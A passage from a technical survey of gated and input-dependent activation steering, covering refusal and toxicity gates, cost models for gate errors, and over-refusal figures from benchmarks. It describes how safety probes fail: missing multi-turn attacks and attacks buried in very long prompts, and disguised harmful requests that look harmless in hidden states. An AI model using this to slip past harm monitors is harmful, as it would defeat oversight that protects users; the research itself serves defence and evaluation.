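CAST looks much better here than in the DSAS comparison, coming close to DSAS on Gemma 3 and beating it on Qwen 3. Fereidouni and colleagues also ran their own versions of the baselines, and they checked CAST's condition at every token instead of once per prompt. The models and data differ as well, so the two studies don't give a reliable ranking of CAST and DSAS.

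GAPS's success is a little surprising because the architecture gives individual coordinates no special role. If the activation space and a logistic gate's weights were rotated together, the gate's output would stay the same, but GAPS would make different edits. The gain may mean that some coordinates track toxicity fairly closely. It may also mean that making any edit smaller reduces side effects, which would allow a higher strength at the same level of side effects.

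### Valid and invalid arguments need opposite edits

Lee and colleagues added the refusal vector for some categories and subtracted it for others because they wanted the model to behave differently in each. Valentino, Kim and colleagues found a task on which the goal is always the same, yet some inputs need v added and others need it subtracted (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, 2025).

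The task is to judge whether an argument is logically valid. Models tend to accept arguments with plausible conclusions and reject those with implausible ones, a bias known as the content effect. For example, from "all apples are fruits" and "all apples are edible fruits", it doesn't follow that all edible fruits are fruits, but a model may call the argument valid because the conclusion is obviously true. The researchers generated about 16,000 such arguments, covering all four combinations of validity and plausibility.

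The steering vector was the mean hidden state when the model answered correctly minus the mean when it answered wrongly. Applying it with a positive strength raised accuracy on invalid arguments, while a negative strength raised accuracy on valid ones. The simplest explanation is that the vector mostly pushes the model towards answering "invalid" rather than towards the correct answer.

A constant vector still helped six of the eight models tested without worked examples in the prompt. If a model answers "valid" too often, pushing every answer towards "invalid" can correct this. The best strength for Llama 3.2 1B raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and cut the content effect, an average of the accuracy gaps between types of argument, from 44.0 to 6.4 points. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, however, the best constant strength was zero, because every other strength gave a worse ratio of accuracy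 to content effect.

For those two models, the researchers made the sign depend on the input. They first adapted CAST by computing one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, and choosing the sign according to which had the higher similarity to the hidden state. They then replaced these vectors with a nearest-neighbour gate, and called the result K-CAST. It works as follows:

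1. Store the hidden state of every training argument, together with its label.
2. For a new argument, find the k stored states with the highest cosine similarity to its hidden state.
3. If most of them are valid, subtract αv. Otherwise, add αv.

| | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B: accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.79 | 17.50 | 85.29 | 7.12 |
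| CAST | 81.04 | 15.74 | 85.86 | 4.42 |
| K-CAST | 92.60 | 4.04 | 85.28 | 5.19 |

On Llama, K-CAST raised accuracy by almost 15 points and removed most of the content effect. Valentino and colleagues attribute its advantage over CAST to the detail CAST loses by averaging many activations into one condition vector. But on Qwen, K-CAST didn't improve accuracy, and CAST reduced the content effect more than K-CAST did.

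The large gain on Llama is hard to interpret because the gate's label is also the answer to the question. A gate that can tell valid arguments from invalid ones has already solved the task, and the vector only has to push the model into giving that answer. A useful baseline would ignore the model's reply and report the majority label of the neighbours. If that were equally accurate, steering would only make the model state the gate's answer. Refusal is different because knowing that a request is harmful gives a reason to refuse but doesn't produce the reply.

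The gain suggests that Llama's hidden states contain information about validity that the model does not use. However, the training and test arguments came from the same generator, which fills a limited set of logical forms with nouns, so a new argument's nearest neighbours may share its form. Recognising familiar forms would be enough to score well on this test but might not help with unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried constant vectors on other reasoning tasks, with uneven results. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

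The vector probably doesn't isolate validity either. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that steering vectors for validity and plausibility are very similar, and that models in which they are more similar show a stronger content effect. Adding the plausibility vector changed judgements of validity, and adding the validity vector changed judgements of plausibility. Models may partly merge the two concepts, or both vectors may push the model towards positive answers in general.

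### A gate outside the model would give the same replies

CAST's refusal rates show that the hidden states contain enough information to separate the two sets of prompts, and that the behaviour vector works on most of the prompts the gate selects. They don't show whether the model itself uses anything like the condition vector, because the gate affects replies only by switching the behaviour vector on or off. If a separate program read the text of the prompt and made the same decisions as the gate, the steered model would write exactly the same replies.

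A condition vector can correspond only loosely to its concept. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the harm gate fires when the score is below 0.048, so it selects prompts whose hidden states are almost perpendicular to the "harmful" vector. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a more harmful prompt should lie further along a harm direction, but the grid search doesn't require this. It accepts any layer and either comparison sign, as long as they separate the training prompts. K-CAST doesn't need a condition direction, and it was the best gate on Llama.

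The evidence for selectivity is much stronger. When researchers used the same vector with and without a gate, the gated version either kept most of the intended effect while avoiding most of the harm to other inputs, or achieved a larger effect with the same harm. This held for CAST on seven models and for DSAS with several steering methods. But even when the average effect is high, the vector can still push some prompts of the targeted type the wrong way, like the anti-steerable inputs Tan and colleagues found.

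To test whether a condition vector affects the model's behavior, a researcher would have to intervene on the condition itself, as Zhao and colleagues did when they added their harmfulness direction to the model's activations on harmless requests. The same experiment with CAST's condition vector could show no effect even if the gate classified every prompt correctly.

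## What a gate presupposes and what happens when it misclassifies

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. In a **false activation**, it fires on an input outside its type, so a harmless question gets the refusal vector. In a **missed activation**, it stays off on an input within its type, so a harmful request gets the model's ordinary reply. Gated steering works as intended only if five premises hold:

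| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hidden state shows whether the input belongs to the type | The gate does little better than guessing |
| One boundary separates the type from other inputs in every context | The gate works on familiar data but fires too often or too rarely elsewhere |
| The gate can read the type before the model needs steering | The unwanted reply has already begun when the gate fires |
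| One behaviour vector suits every input of the type | The gate recognises an input correctly, and the vector still pushes it the wrong way |
| Steering does not disturb later gate readings | The gate switches off too early or keeps firing for too long |

Hidden states usually carry information about the input type. The toxicity gates in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, fitted to 64 sentences, correctly classified 76% to 80% of 600 new comments, depending on the model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) had better results detecting harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba, which uses a recurrent state in place of attention. On harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and structure, their probe had an AUROC of 0.99, while a classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54. When they left the hardest category of prompts out of training,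 the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78.

The gate also has to identify the input's type in time to act on it. A gate that checks only the prompt can't react to harmful content that first appears in the reply. A gate that runs at every token can, but the model has already written some of that content by the time the gate fires. Timing also matters within a single token, because a gate can control only edits at its own layer or later. Steering often works best before the layer where a concept is easiest to read, so a researcher may have to choose between a less accurate gate and a less effective vector. Deciding once from the prompt and then steering only the reply avoids this tradeoff.

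Even a perfect gate doesn't improve the vector. In Braun and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, constant vectors pushed about a third of inputs the wrong way, and a gate that opened on those inputs would not have prevented it.

Steering also changes the hidden states that later gates receive. If adding αv at one layer changes the state h at a later gate by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, then a linear gate's score w·h changes by about αw·Jv. A negative change makes the later gate less likely to fire. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* describes this as an advantage, because later layers add less once earlier ones have pushed the state away from toxicity. Its gates are trained on unsteered states, but a version trained on steered states performed about as well overall, so the mismatch between training and use may matter little there.

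A gate can also keep itself on. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the tokens a model writes after a harmful prompt score as harmful too, so a gate that ran at every token would keep triggering the intervention and push the whole reply towards refusal. They therefore decide once per prompt whether to intervene.

Even small changes to the text can change a probe's classification. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared runs that differed only in numerical details such as rounding. The classification flipped in 0.12% to 0.15% of cases where both runs had produced the same tokens, but in 12.9% of cases where the tokens had diverged. These runs involved no steering, but steering is meant to change the text, so a gate tested on unsteered replies may behave quite differently on steered ones.

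### From context-independent behaviour to context-independent types

Gating relaxes the assumption that a behaviour keeps its direction and effect in every context. But a linear gate adds an assumption about the input type: there must be a direction w and a cut-off θ such that

w·h > θ for inputs within the type, and w·h < θ for all others,

in every context where the model runs. A linear gate thus moves the assumption of context-independence from the behaviour to the input type. If harmfulness looks different in a story, a long conversation or another language, the gate can fail there even though the refusal vector would have worked.

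This exchange can still be worthwhile, because recognising a type of input may require less than controlling a behaviour. Recognition only requires scores to fall on the correct side of a boundary, while control depends on later layers responding to the added vector in the intended way. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, their detector's direction identified harm well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, so they had to steer with a difference of means instead. A gate can also use a curved boundary or combine several directions.

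However, a gate requires its scores to stay comparable across contexts, which adding a fixed vector does not. If a new context shifts every hidden state by the same amount, adding v still moves each one by v. But the shift also changes the gate's scores, which can leave the cut-off in the wrong place, as with the lowered probe scores described earlier.

### What each kind of error costs

Whether a gate is worth using depends on how often it errs and how much each error costs. Suppose that a share p of inputs belongs to the target type. The gate fires on a share t of these, its hit rate, and on a share f of all other inputs, its false-activation rate. Let m be the cost of leaving a target input untreated and c the cost of steering an input that doesn't need it. If steering always works on target inputs, the average costs per input are:

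- doing nothing: pm
- a constant vector: (1 − p)c
- a gate: p(1 − t)m + (1 − p)fc

The gate beats the constant vector when

(1 − p)(1 − f)c > p(1 − t)m,

which means that the needless steering it avoids outweighs the target inputs it misses. It beats doing nothing when

ptm > (1 − p)fc,

which means that its hits are worth more than its false activations cost.

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are harmful, a gate with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-activation rate fires on 90 of the 100 harmful inputs and misses 10. It also fires on 198 of the 9,900 harmless inputs. The table shows the total loss for several values of m, with c set to 1.

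| Cost of an untreated harmful input | Do nothing | Constant vector | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,900 | 208 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 298 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,198 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,900 | 10,198 |

The gate is the best of the three options when m/c is between 2.2 and 970. Below that range, its false activations do more harm than its hits prevent. Above it, the 10 misses do so much harm that steering every input is better.

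Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives

[t / (1 − t)] / [f / (1 − f)],

which is 441 here. The base rate p has cancelled out, so the width of the range depends only on the gate. A lower base rate moves the whole range upwards. If only 0.1% of inputs are harmful, the same gate is best between about 22 and 9,800. Any gate with t greater than f is the best option for some ratio of costs, and a gate with t equal to f never is.

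Only 31% of the inputs that trigger this gate (90 of 288) are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, its precision would be 98%. Its F1 score would be 0.94 on that set and 0.46 when 1% of inputs are harmful. Lee and colleagues set CAST's threshold by F1 on balanced data. This method doesn't account for how common harmful inputs are in use or how serious each type of error is.

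In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose a cut-off by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. In the final score, false alarms on harmless security questions get a weight of only 2. Because the weights multiply rates, 50 corresponds to (1 − p)c and 5 to pm. If 1% of real prompts were attacks, these weights would imply that a missed attack is about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

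The assumption that steering always works is generous. If steering removes only a share s of the harm from a target input, both limits on m/c must be divided by s. If s is two-thirds, the gate in the example is the best option when m/c is between 3.3 and about 1,460. If the vector does as much harm as good on the target inputs, s is zero and doing nothing is best. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar gap between detection and benefit, where intervening on a critic's verdicts can lower an agent's success rate even though the critic has an AUROC of 0.94.

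For refusal, a developer can return a fixed refusal whenever the gate fires instead of using the vector. Bosco and Srinivasan tried this with their own detector, and their gated vector performed only as well as the fixed refusal. The vector is more useful when the target behaviour is something like a less toxic style, which no fixed reply can supply.

The inequalities also assume that a false activation does the same damage as a constant vector. But researchers often use a gate to steer harder. The DSAS examples of steering away from bananas use a strength of 1 for constant steering and 2 with the gate. Each false activation may therefore do more damage than the constant vector would have done on the same input.

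### Error rates on unfamiliar inputs

A gate can keep ranking inputs correctly while its error rates change a lot. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 2.33 then gives a false-activation rate of 1%. If a change raises every score by 1.3, harmful inputs outrank harmless ones as often as before, so AUROC stays the same, but the false-activation rate at the same cut-off rises to 15%.

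Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a probe's error rates change when a developer replaces the model behind it. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probes and cut-offs to the model's successor. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Going from the base version of Mistral 7B to the chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. A later update to the Mistral chat model reduced the share of harmful prompts detected from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

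The larger of these changes in false positives came with a higher hit rate, 79.1% in the chat version against 39.6%. But at a base rate of 1%, the range of m/c in which such a gate is the best option moves from 2.5–162 to 19–402. If an untreated harmful input does ten times as much harm as needless steering, the gate was worth using before the change but now does more harm than good.

Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for most of the shifts that Shire and Kim saw, so a simple remedy is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and reset the cut-off. This brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study. Changes of context within one model are harder to correct for, because each context would need its own cut-off and the system would have to recognise which context it was in.

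Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes cope with such changes of context. The table compares three of their designs. One averages the scores of all tokens, another uses the highest-scoring tokens, and the third uses the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens. (The last two also process the hidden states with a small neural network first, so the way of combining tokens isn't the only difference.)

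| Inputs | Average | Highest tokens | Highest 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False activations** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.04% | 6.71% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 82.14% | 1.23% |
| **Missed activations** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.51% | 8.58% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | 63.32% | 20.85% | 26.25% |
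| Attacks within very long prompts | 99.13% | 0.0% | 3.03% |

The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt, so averaging almost eliminates its effect. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens that could score high by accident. The window reduces both problems but helps less with attacks that emerge over several turns. The probes missed these attacks at high rates even though the training data included such conversations.

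At a base rate of 1%, a gate with the averaging probe's error rates would be the best option on short prompts for m/c between 1.2 and about 720. On very long prompts, the range shrinks to roughly 60 to 100. A developer who had tested only short prompts would not see the range shrink.

Probe performance also drops sharply when the subject or source of the data changes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes three earlier results. In the first, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious inputs could score over 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and failed to generalise. In the second, leaving a whole dataset out of training lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points compared with ordinary cross-validation. In the third, probes detected only 43% of target inputs at a false-positive rate of 1% once the data changed. *Relative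 Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for standard probes moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, and an average of 0.78 for safety probes moved between datasets.

David and Fomin found a partial remedy. They append a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt, read the hidden state at the end of that instruction, then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B, which already scored highly. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the act of classifying seems to make the input type easier to read. But David and Fomin point out that the gain is in ranking, so it doesn't ensure that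 an existing cut-off still works.

### Hard gates, soft gates and combinations

A hard gate adds either the whole vector or nothing, while a soft gate adds a fraction g of it. If both harms are proportional to the size of the displacement, the earlier inequalities also apply to soft gates, with the hit rate t replaced by the average of g on target inputs and f by its average on other inputs. A soft gate then has no advantage over a hard gate with the same averages.

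Behaviour often doesn't change in proportion to the strength of an intervention. When Sheng and colleagues raised AlphaSteer's strength from 0.4 to 0.5, the refusal rate on one set of requests rose from 0% to 84%. If the effect jumps like this, a soft gate that applies 30% of full strength to a harmless prompt may do no damage, but one that applies 50% to a harmful prompt may also have no effect, which can amount to a missed activation.

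A soft gate's output is also easy to misread as the chance that the input needs steering. The DSAS gates learn from equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences, and on balanced test data their outputs matched the true frequencies well. An output of 0.9 means the activation is about nine times as typical of toxic text as of neutral text. If only 1% of text is toxic, the odds of toxicity are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a chance of about 8%. The method would still add 90% of the vector. The researchers reply that the gate only has to rank tokens correctly, since the overall strength can be adjusted, but lowering that strength also weakens the intervention on toxic text.

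Some gates stay on once they have fired. Lee and colleagues describe a version of CAST in which a condition met during generation adds the behaviour vector at every later step. In a long reply, even a rare error is then likely to matter. Suppose a gate has a 0.1% chance of a false activation at each token, independently of the others. A gate that can switch off again would wrongly steer about one token in a thousand, but one that stays on would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of having fired by the thousandth token. Errors at neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still grow with the length of the reply.

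Errors also build up when a developer joins several gates with "or". If five gates each have a false-activation rate of 2% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires on a harmless input is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, that means about 950 false activations instead of 198, and precision falls below 9%. The combined rate could range from 2%, if all the gates made their mistakes on the same inputs, to 10%, if no two gates did.

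Reversing a gate with "not" swaps its two error rates. Suppose a gate for health questions has a hit rate of 90% and a false-activation rate of 2%. A health assistant that uses it to refuse everything else will refuse 98% of other questions, but also the 10% of health questions that the gate misses. Most people would presumably ask such an assistant about health, so a miss rate that looked tolerable in the original gate could be a serious problem here.

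### Uninformative gates and confidently wrong ones

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* presents its soft gate as safe even when it fails, because a gate that has learned nothing falls back to ordinary steering. That fallback, which was at half strength in the noise tests mentioned earlier, is only as safe as ordinary steering.

If t and f are both 0.5 and harm is proportional to the displacement, the gate does harm halfway between doing nothing and adding the constant vector. If that vector makes a model refuse most harmless questions, applying it at half strength could still be quite damaging.

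More importantly, noise produces a gate that has learned nothing, and a gate can also learn the wrong thing. Suppose that all the toxic training sentences are informal and all the neutral ones are formal. The gate may learn to detect informality. On formal insults and informal small talk, it could then output 0.1 for the toxic text and 0.9 for the harmless text. Take the 10,000 inputs again, with m/c at 99, so that doing nothing and using a constant vector both cost 9,900:

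| Gate | Average output on target inputs | Average output on others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,980 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9,900 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 17,820 |

The confidently wrong gate is almost twice as bad as either alternative. The truth probe described earlier had this kind of reversal: it was wrong almost every time on the opposite kind of number comparison.

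One variant tested in the DSAS paper multiplies the gate's output by 2A − 1, or by zero if that is negative, where A is the classifier's cross-validation accuracy. This switches off an uninformative gate, for which A is about 0.5. It doesn't protect against a gate that has learned to detect informality instead of toxicity. Cross-validation tests the gate on held-out sentences from the same collection, where informality still predicts toxicity, so A might be 0.95 and the gate would keep 90% of its strength. The problem would show up only in test data where informality doesn't predict toxicity.

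### Borderline inputs and shared errors

False activations are concentrated on harmless inputs that resemble the target type, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe flagged harmless security questions about eleven times as often as ordinary prompts. In Shire and Kim's study, the Mistral update that raised the overall false-positive rate to 15% had a larger effect on XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 safe prompts worded to sound dangerous. At layer 16, the probe flagged 48.0% of these prompts after the update, up from 5.3%.

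Whether a low average false-activation rate is acceptable therefore depends on who uses the model. An average of 1% could be fine for the general public and still make the model nearly useless to a security researcher, whose questions are mostly borderline.

Chat models already refuse many such requests without any gate, a problem known as over-refusal. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that unsteered Llama 3.1 8B answered only 43% of the harmless prompts in the hardest part of OR-Bench, another benchmark for over-refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan's gate flagged almost none of the safe XSTest prompts but 21% of these harder ones. The gate raised the refusal rate on the harder prompts from 32.5% to 46.3%.

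Because the gate reads the model's own hidden states, it might make the same mistakes as the model. False activations would then do less harm, since steering a harmless prompt that the model would refuse anyway changes little, but missed activations would do more. Suppose a model already refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and a gate detects 90. If their errors are independent, the gate catches about 18 of the 20 requests that the model would have answered. If all 10 of the gate's misses are among those 20, it catches only 10. Its hit rate on the requests that the model would otherwise answer is then 50%, although a test on all harmful requests would show 90%.

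Bosco and Srinivasan's figures give little evidence that the gate and the unsteered model tend to raise false alarms on the same prompts. The gate flagged 21% of the prompts, and refusals rose by 13.8 percentage points. If steering only added refusals, the unsteered model already refused at most 7.2 of those 21 points, or about a third of the flagged prompts. It also refused about a third of all the prompts, so the overlap was no greater than would be expected by chance.

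A gate's misses are more likely to coincide with the model's own failures to refuse, because a gate can't detect harm that the hidden state doesn't represent. Goyal and Daumé found that deliberately disguised harmful requests produce hidden states close to those of harmless requests. A gate has a better chance of detecting harm when the model represents it but answers anyway. This seems possible, given Zhao and colleagues' evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

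A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kramár and colleagues classified requests with a probe on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash and, when the probe's score was uncertain, prompted the same model to classify the request. With about 8% of requests passed to the prompted model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Two classifiers based on the same model therefore seem to make partly different errors.

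## Interventions whose direction changes with the input

A gate can prevent a vector from being applied to inputs that it would push the wrong way, but pushing those inputs the right way takes a different vector. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 choose or compute a direction for each input. The simplest picks from a handful of stored directions, and the most flexible trains a network with nearly 100 million parameters. In their developers' tests, most of these methods beat a constant vector. They may do so because concepts are context-dependent or non-linear, but a flexible method can also win for other reasons.

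### Choosing from a few directions

*IDEEA* replaces the single vector with a short list. It works on individual attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention component, and treats each head separately:

1. Record the head's activations on positive examples, which show the target behaviour, and on negative ones, which violate it.
2. Split each group into the same number of clusters, from two to six.
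3. Pair every negative cluster with one positive cluster, and take the direction from the first centre to the second.
4. When the model runs, pick one of these directions based on the head's current activation.

Suppose the negative clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the positive ones at (4, 0) and (3, 7). One pairing gives the directions (4, 0) and (3, 3), which are 45° apart. The other gives (3, 7) and (4, −4), which are about 112° apart. The method keeps the pairing whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity, here the first. It therefore assumes that the best direction varies between inputs but all the directions for one concept point roughly the same way. The average direction is (3.5, 1.5) in both pairings. If the clusters are the same size, this average equals the ordinary difference of means.

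The researchers tested two rules for the last step. The first uses the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster centre. The second uses the direction most closely aligned with the current activation, so that the edit turns the activation as little as possible. For an activation at (1, 0.5), the nearest centre is (0, 0), so the first rule picks (4, 0). The second picks (3, 3), which is 18° from the activation.

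The main test used TruthfulQA and scored answers on being both true and informative, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing every question. Across six models, *IDEEA* reports an average gain of 9.9% over the best constant baseline, based on cross-validated scores. The table shows the scores when the researchers tuned each method on all the test questions, which were very close to the cross-validated ones.

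| Model | No steering | Best constant vector | SEA | IDEEA (better rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.823 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.795 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.276 | 0.572 |

SEA (spectral editing of activations) uses projections to keep the parts of a hidden state associated with truthful answers and remove those associated with untruthful ones. Like ablation, it applies the same rule to every input, but the resulting displacement varies. The 9.9% figure appears to be calculated without SEA and with whichever IDEEA rule did better on each model. Counting SEA as a baseline lowers the average gain in the table from 8.4% to 5.0%. The results therefore favour IDEEA over constant vectors, but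 much less clearly over fixed rules in general.

The researchers suggest that truthful answers come in several types, such as confident statements, hedges and refusals, and that a single direction pushes a model towards whichever type it produces most easily. When they added a constant vector to the same kind of heads in Llama 2 7B, 31% of answers were refusals, compared with 8% under IDEEA's alignment rule. SEA also reduced refusals to 8%, so reducing them doesn't require a choice of directions. In a separate test on prompts designed to elicit toxic text, 91.7% of replies were safe with a constant vector from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into interpretable directions), compared with 84.7% with IDEEA.

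### Curved steps and local directions

In the earlier example, hidden states with the concept lay at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and those without it lay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The difference of means is zero, but the square of the first coordinate separates the two groups.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such products of coordinates. It maps each activation to new coordinates with a polynomial version of PCA, takes a step along the difference of means in those coordinates, and converts the result back into an activation. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates left out. In the example, a step that increases the squared coordinate moves (1, 0) to the right and (−1, 0) to the left. The displacement depends on the current activation, although the step in the new coordinates is always the same. The method assumes that a polynomial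 of degree two or three captures the shape of the data.

On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, curveball steering beat a constant vector in seven of eight comparisons across two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. On Phi, it raised the probability of the corrigible answer by 93.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the constant vector. For humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness in free-form replies, curveball steering won three comparisons, lost four and tied one.

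The constant vector never moved Phi's multiple-choice answers by more than 2.9 points, so it may have been a weak baseline. Raval and colleagues chose layers where the concept was easy to separate, which are often not the best layers for steering.

They also looked for local directions by dividing the negative activations for corrigibility into clusters and computing a separate difference of means between each cluster and its matching positive examples. These directions differed clearly from the global one and fell into two groups. Oddly, this analysis used the Llama model, where corrigibility was the only multiple-choice task on which the constant vector did better (21 points against 17).

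Noise alone can produce different local directions. The negative and positive activations in a pair can be written as s + n and s + v + m, where s is what they share, v is the concept's effect, and n and m are unrelated variation. Their difference is v + m − n. Over all the pairs, n and m average out. But if a cluster contains the negative activations that lie furthest to the right, n will usually point right in that cluster, and the average difference will tilt to the left. Each cluster then has its own direction even if v is the same everywhere. Grouping the pairs by something unrelated to n, such as the topic of the question, would avoid this problem.

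Their evidence that the activation space is curved has a similar weakness. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates. They then compared the length of the shortest path between two points, measured after decoding, with the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates, and treated a ratio other than 1 as evidence of curvature. But a decoder that doubled every distance would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space.

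### Positions, directions and lengths

Braun found that the lengths of the differences between paired activations have a single, roughly symmetric peak in every dataset. This result is compatible with claims about clusters, because differences of the same length can point in different directions. For example, if half of the pairs shift by (2, 0) and the other half by (0, 2), the differences form two clusters, but every difference has length 2.

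To show that a concept needs several directions, a researcher has to find groups among the differences between positive and negative activations, and show that those groups affect behaviour. Clusters among the activations themselves are not enough. Suppose the negative activations lie around (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the concept shifts all of them by (0, 2). The positive and negative activations then form four clusters, but the same vector, (0, 2), is right for every input. K-means, the clustering method in *IDEEA*, also returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the data have no gaps.

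### Predicting a vector from the input

A network can also compute a new direction for each input. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, did this with LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They paired each training question with a completion showing the desired behaviour and, separately, with one showing the undesired behaviour, and recorded the difference between the two final hidden states. They then trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units to predict this difference from the hidden state at the end of the question. They added the predicted vector at every token of the reply.

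The direction depends on the question but stays the same throughout the reply. The method assumes that the question's hidden state contains enough information to determine a suitable vector, and that the appended completions represent the behaviour well.

In a safety test, the right reply depended on the question. The model was supposed to avoid helping with harmful activities and to recommend a professional for legal, financial and health questions. The table compares the learned vectors with two constant vectors. Parekh and colleagues tuned the strength of each method while limiting the loss in reply quality to 10%.

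| | No steering | Average of all training vectors | Average using harm-related completions only | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated unsafe, averaged over cut-offs | 27.6% | 16.1% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| Advice questions referred to a professional | 25.0% | 32.9% | 27.6% | 39.5% |

The learned vector did best on both measures, but each constant vector came fairly close on one. The referral rates are consistent with a test set of 76 advice questions, which would put the learned vector only five answers ahead of the first constant vector. A gate that chose between two constant vectors, one for each kind of reply, might do about as well.

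A second test asked whether a given object appeared in an image. On the version with randomly chosen absent objects, accuracy was 84.1% without steering, 83.5% with the average vector and 87.7% with the learned one. The average vector was unlikely to help because each training vector points from the wrong answer to the right one. The right answer was "yes" half of the time and "no" the other half, so much of the difference cancels in the average. To predict the vector, the network has to infer which answer is right. As with the gate for valid arguments described earlier, the gain shows that the hidden state contains information that the model doesn't fully use, but it doesn't show that a concept of hallucination changes direction.

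*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) applies the same method to text, including 13 of the multiple-choice sets used by Tan and colleagues. The table shows the share of inputs that moved in the intended direction.

| Model and task | Constant vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 75.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, multiple choice | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, free-form truthfulness | 63.8% | 69.1% |
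| Qwen 1.5 14B, free-form truthfulness | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, free-form safety | 47.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, free-form safety | 66.7% | 68.8% |

On Llama, the multiple-choice gain persisted when the researchers added lines to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. But a constant vector averages over the answer letters, whereas a network can learn from the question which letter matches the behaviour and push towards it. The gains were smaller on free-form answers, which have no letters, and one was negative. Much of the network's multiple-choice advantage on Llama may therefore come from the answer letters.

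### Paths made of several steps

In the flow-based method of Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, the direction can change during a single edit. A network computes a velocity u(h, t, c) from the current hidden state h, the elapsed time t and a written description c of the target concept. It also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens. The edit consists of N moves,

h ← h + (T/N) · u(h, t, c),

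with a new velocity after each one. If u were constant, the moves would add up to Tu, so T acts as the steering strength.

For example, let the velocity at (a, b) be (−b, a), which is perpendicular to the state. With T = 1, a single move takes (1, 0) to (1, 1). Two moves take it to (1, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 1). With many small moves, the path approaches an arc of a circle.

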